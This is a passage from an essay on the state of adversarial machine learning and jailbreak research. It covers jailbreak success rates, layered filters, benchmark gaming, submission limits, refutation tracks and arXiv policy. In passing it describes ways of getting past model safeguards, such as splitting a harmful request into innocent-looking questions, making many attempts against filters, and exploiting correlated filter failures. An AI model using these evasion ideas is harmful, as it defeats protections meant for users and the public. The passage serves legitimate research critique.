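Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including that the field looks less rigorous because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Some evidence supports this. All 30 jailbreaks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt in 2026 targeted commercial models, whereas only 20% of the security papers from 2019 to 2021 that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real machine learning systems. But the two samples cover different kinds of paper, and testing a real product isn't the same as studying what real attackers do. Even on this view, progress has become harder to measure.

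Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier must still label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, whatever the user writes. Some researchers therefore look for signs of a harmful reply inside the model before it produces one. But a user can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. Researchers also once hoped to detect adversarial images from signals inside a classifier, but later attacks got past those detectors.

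Newer models also seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true, but they distinguish between a typical attack and the most effective one. On GPT-5.1, the 30 rebuilt jailbreaks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but the best succeeded 94% of the time, so an attacker who knew which one to use would nearly always succeed.

Finally, companies may not need a perfect model if they surround it with enough safeguards. If three filters each independently miss 10% of attacks, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of getting past all three. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with 2% for one who makes 20, so closing suspicious accounts early can matter as much as adding another filter. The monitor that Eykholt and colleagues tested on image classifiers also worked by detecting repeated attempts. Real filters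 probably don't fail independently, though, since wording that gets past one may get past the others.

Rando and colleagues also object that complicated, secret safeguards prevent outsiders from testing a system properly. They note that keeping researchers out has contributed to serious breaches in other areas of security. A company may reasonably accept that risk in exchange for fewer successful attacks, but then the public has to take the company's word for how safe the product is.

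The claim that the field is "not making any progress" is probably too strong if progress includes making attacks rarer or harder to carry out. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that researchers have no agreed way to tell how much safer one system is than another.

### What new rules can change for an author

An author who is deciding whether to write a paper could, in principle, estimate:

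expected payoff = p(V − rL) − C

Here p is the chance of acceptance, V is what an accepted paper is worth to the author, and C is the cost of the work. The chance that someone later refutes an accepted paper is r, and L is what the author loses if that happens.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 10, L is 5 and r is 1%. The risk of refutation then lowers the value of an accepted paper only from 10 to 9.95. If refutations became much more common (r = 20%) and more damaging (L = 10), the value would fall to 8, a 20% cut that has the same effect as lowering the chance of acceptance from 25% to 20%. Later correction can therefore deter weak papers, but only if it is common and people notice it.

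| Proposal | Acts mainly on | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what a paper is for | Acceptance | Authors choose the easier label |
| Shared benchmarks and fixed budgets | Acceptance | Authors optimize for the benchmark |
| More credit for defenses | Acceptance | More weak defenses |
| Limits on submissions | Cost | Honorary coauthors, papers sent elsewhere |
| Public code as a condition of acceptance | Cost and later correction | More work for honest authors too |
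| A refutations track | Later correction | Mistaken or hostile refutations |
| A reproducibility track | Later correction | A preference for papers that are easy to rerun |

### Stating what a paper is for

Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it studies a real vulnerability or a scientific question, and reviewers to judge it accordingly. A paper about a real vulnerability could use a loose definition of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. A paper about a scientific question would need a narrow, formally defined problem with results that other researchers can measure the same way.

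This would make it harder to publish a paper that neither reveals a new danger nor answers a well-defined question. For example, a jailbreak that scores five points higher than an older one on a standard list of requests may do neither. Rando proposes a similar bar in a blog post against such papers.

Writing the statement takes authors almost no effort, so the proposal depends entirely on reviewers to enforce it. If they don't, authors will pick whichever label is easier to defend. No one has measured an effect.

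Machine learning papers submitted to USENIX's 2027 security conference must already describe the attacker and explain how general and practical the attack is. An author whose attack needs 30% of a hospital's access log would have to defend that assumption. The rules also exclude work on robustness to mere noise, so many out-of-distribution papers would have to go elsewhere. ACM ASIACCS's 2027 *Call for Papers* goes further and discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning. Such rules may reduce the number of weak papers at one conference without reducing the number that people write.

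### Shared benchmarks and fixed budgets

If authors had to test every new attack with the same requests, judge and number of attempts as older attacks, they would gain less from choosing favorable conditions. They could also save time by reusing published scores instead of rerunning every older attack. DomainBed and the equal-budget comparison by He and colleagues show that testing methods under the same conditions can shrink or reverse reported gains, but they don't show that authors behave differently once a shared benchmark exists.

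The main danger is that researchers start working toward the benchmark instead of the problem it represents. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defense uses the benchmark's own judge as a filter and blocks every reply the judge labels harmful. Suppose an attack gets harmful replies to 80 of 100 requests, and the judge flags 56 of them. The filter blocks those 56, but the other 24 reach the attacker. The same judge then scores those 24 as harmless, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 0% when the true rate is 24%.

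Benchmark organizers could reduce this problem by keeping the final judge secret or having people read a sample of the replies. However, a secret judge is harder for other researchers to check, and human readers are expensive.

A popular benchmark can also spread its flaws, as WikiMIA did in research on membership inference. Fixing the number of attempts has a similar weakness. If everyone reports results for 100 attempts, authors will tune their attacks for 100, and readers will learn little about an attacker who has only five. Reporting the success rate at several limits avoids this with little extra work.

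### More credit for defenses

Zhang, who counted attack and defense papers in surveys, argues that defenses should get more credit but doesn't propose a specific way to give it. Conferences could make defense papers more rewarding to write, relative to attack papers, by reserving places for them, giving them prizes, or accepting ones with more modest claims.

USENIX already has a prize that favors defenses. According to its 2027 call for papers, the Internet Defense Prize, created in 2014 and funded by Meta, rewards working prototypes that make the internet more secure, particularly through prevention and defense. Even so, Zhang found 3.5 attack papers for every defense paper from USENIX Security. The ratio might have been higher without the prize, but an award that few papers can win probably doesn't affect most authors' choice of topic.

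Accepting more defenses could make things worse, since Tramèr and colleagues found that all 13 defenses they retested were weaker than claimed. Rewarding narrow claims that survive an attack by someone else would be safer. A conference could, for instance, accept a defense provisionally, pay an independent team to attack it for a week, and publish both results together. Authors would then lose less by reporting a modest number, and would have a reason to look for weaknesses before the other team did. This would cost money and require skilled attackers, who are already scarce.

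### Limits at conferences

Limits on submissions make each submission more costly to the author, because it uses up a place that another paper could have had.

| Conference | Rule for authors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | At most 20 papers, and only one on which no author is qualified to review | Not specified in the announcement |
| USENIX Security 2027 | At most seven papers per cycle | Chairs keep the seven with the lowest submission numbers |
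| IEEE S&P 2027 | At most six papers per cycle | Chairs reject all of that author's papers in the cycle |
| ICML 2026 | Papers by the same author on related topics must cite and discuss each other | Chairs may reject all papers by the authors involved |

The high limits affect very few people. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to its 2026 conference, and that none of them had more than 20 accepted. Someone who writes an attack paper every two months, or six a year, stays within every numerical limit in the table if at least one coauthor is a qualified reviewer. These limits mostly affect the heads of large research groups, who coauthor many papers.

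ICLR's limit of one paper could change more. Suppose a newcomer has six months and can write either three quick papers, each with a 15% chance of acceptance, or one careful paper with a 30% chance. Without a limit, the quick papers are the better choice because they average 0.45 acceptances, compared with 0.30 for the careful one. If the newcomer can submit only one paper, the careful one is better, since a single quick paper averages 0.15. But the newcomer can still send the three quick papers to three different conferences and average 0.45 acceptances again.

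About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, and about 40% of those came from authors with more than one such paper. The limit of one such paper per author would therefore have affected about 8% of all submissions. It would have removed fewer than that, because each of these authors could still have submitted one. ICLR expects the share of papers with no reviewing author to be much higher in 2027, so the limit may matter more then.

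In 2026, the chairs rejected a quarter of these papers without review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. Still, ICLR says many of these papers were excellent. It also admits that the rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade their names as coauthors, and that the limit of 20 is partly meant to curb this. ICLR plans to share data on the results.

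ICML's rule addresses repetitive attack papers more directly. Agarwal and colleagues explain that reviewers must treat an author's other submissions as prior work. If a group applies one jailbreak to five models and submits five papers, each must add something beyond the other four. The rule doesn't help when five different groups write the papers.

### Who pays when an author exceeds the limit

Strict penalties can harm people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a professor registers seven papers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, each with a different student who has no other submission. The chairs would reject all seven, and every student would lose their only chance in that cycle. If the professor had instead registered eight such papers for USENIX Security, the chairs would reject only the one with the highest submission number. That would still hurt the student, who would lose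 their only submission, more than the professor, who would lose one of eight.

Cao, Li and colleagues, in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025), study how to choose which papers to reject when authors exceed a submission limit. They measure fairness by the harm to the worst-off author and by the average harm. Minimizing the harm to the worst-off author is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. A computer can minimize the average harm quickly, and in their case studies their system was fairer than the one used by the vision conference CVPR in 2025. They don't address whether such rejections improve the quality of papers.

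USENIX Security introduced its limit for the 2026 conference, according to that year's call for papers. No one has published a comparison of papers from before and after the limit. IEEE S&P also makes authors wait a year before resubmitting a rejected paper. This discourages them from resubmitting it repeatedly until they get lenient reviewers, though they can still submit it to a different conference in the meantime.

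### Limits on arXiv

arXiv has introduced or tightened three rules, but they hardly affect attack papers. In October 2025, it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that computer science authors may post review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. 404 Media reports that arXiv blamed a flood of papers, worsened by language models, and described the change mainly as stricter enforcement of old rules. Papers with new experimental results, including jailbreaks, are exempt.

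The rule is meant to reduce low-effort papers, but it can also delay papers that criticize the field. Rando and colleagues posted their position paper in February 2025, more than a year before presenting it at ICML. Under the stricter practice, they would have had to wait until a conference or journal accepted it. Critical surveys of attack research face the same delay.

Since January 21, 2026, first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. The rule makes it harder for outsiders to post, but authors who have already posted in the same field don't need an endorsement. The Waseda University list of adversarial papers shows no obvious drop after January, though it can't show how many papers there would have been without the rule.

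Under the third rule, authors who submit unchecked text from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or instructions that the model left in the text. Times Higher Education reports doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce this at scale. Even perfect enforcement would miss the problems with most attack papers, because an author can check every reference and still use a judge that counts empty replies as successes.

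### A track for refutations

Machine learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper or force its authors to withdraw it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conferences review and publish criticism of earlier work, with a link to the original.

One of their examples is "Privacy for Free", which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2022. The paper claimed that dataset condensation could produce models that were both accurate and private. This method replaces a large training set with a much smaller artificial one that trains a similar model. Later that year, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative and did worse than a standard technique. They also objected that the proof assumed something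 stronger than its conclusion. If that is right, the proof may be logically valid but establish nothing new.

The reply was a preprint, while the original had won a prize from a leading conference. A refutations track would let reviewers examine such a reply and give it comparable standing. It would also give critics a publication for their work. In the formula, this raises the critic's p and V, which in turn raises the r that other authors face.

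Researchers currently gain little from publishing criticism of other papers. "Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too" disputed an influential 2019 paper on why adversarial examples exist. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the critique has about 2% as many citations as the original. A criticism can change minds without being cited, but researchers are often judged by their citations.

Some papers are hard to refute because they don't claim anything precise. InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data, was described as private without a definition of privacy. Carlini complained that nobody could write a paper claiming to break it, because it had no stated guarantee. Reviewers for a refutations track could accept the lack of a testable claim as a valid criticism.

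Refutations can be wrong too. Researchers who tested a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere first reported that it wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want the original authors to take part in reviewing refutations, and want reviewers to reject minor complaints. But the original authors have an interest in the outcome, so a conference would have to let them respond but leave the decision to others.

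Opponents of the track can fairly say that good refutations already get published, such as Athalye and colleagues' paper on masked gradients, which appeared at ICML. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of work they don't know, or have ties to the people whose work is being criticized. They admit that part of their case rests on anecdotes and personal experience. They have published several refutations, so they know the obstacles well but would benefit from the track. No one knows whether it would make other authors more careful.

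### Replication and published doubts

NeurIPS chose a narrower approach for 2026 by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. The challenge began at ICLR in 2018 as a community effort to rerun published work. The new track accepts failed reproductions, tests of old claims in new settings and studies that use AI to check papers.

Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A committee then checks whether it suits the track. The track therefore doesn't make a replication easier to publish, but it makes the publication worth more by adding a presentation at a leading conference. The main program accepted 7,896 papers in 2026, so the track would need about 79 studies a year, each on a different paper, to check even 1% of them.

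USENIX Security, by contrast, is dropping replication papers. It invited them for 2026, including studies that refute earlier results, but its call for 2027 lists "No Replication submissions" among the main changes and gives no reason. A researcher who began a replication for that conference now has to submit it elsewhere, which makes starting another riskier.

USENIX does make correction easier by requiring authors to give reviewers their code and data or explain why they can't. Acceptance also depends on making public everything that can be public. Authors may withhold some material because of "adversarial risk", which is sensible for dangerous attacks but could also protect a weak attack from scrutiny. The earlier evidence on artifact committees is mixed, and it doesn't show what this stricter rule will achieve.

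AI agents may change the risk that a paper is refuted more than either track does. Fang and colleagues' agents took about half an hour to rebuild a jailbreak, so a critic no longer needs weeks to begin checking one. People still have to verify the result, as the contradictory verdicts on ICML papers showed.

Each paper accepted at IEEE S&P includes up to 500 words on why the committee accepted it and what concerns remain, so readers can see reviewers' doubts before anyone reruns the experiments. Authors can reply, or revise the paper so that the committee removes a concern. This gives them a reason to narrow inflated claims before publication, and it adds little work for reviewers, who have already written down their objections. To find out whether the published concerns are informative, someone could retest a random sample of attack and defense papers from several years and check whether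 those with the most serious concerns failed more often.
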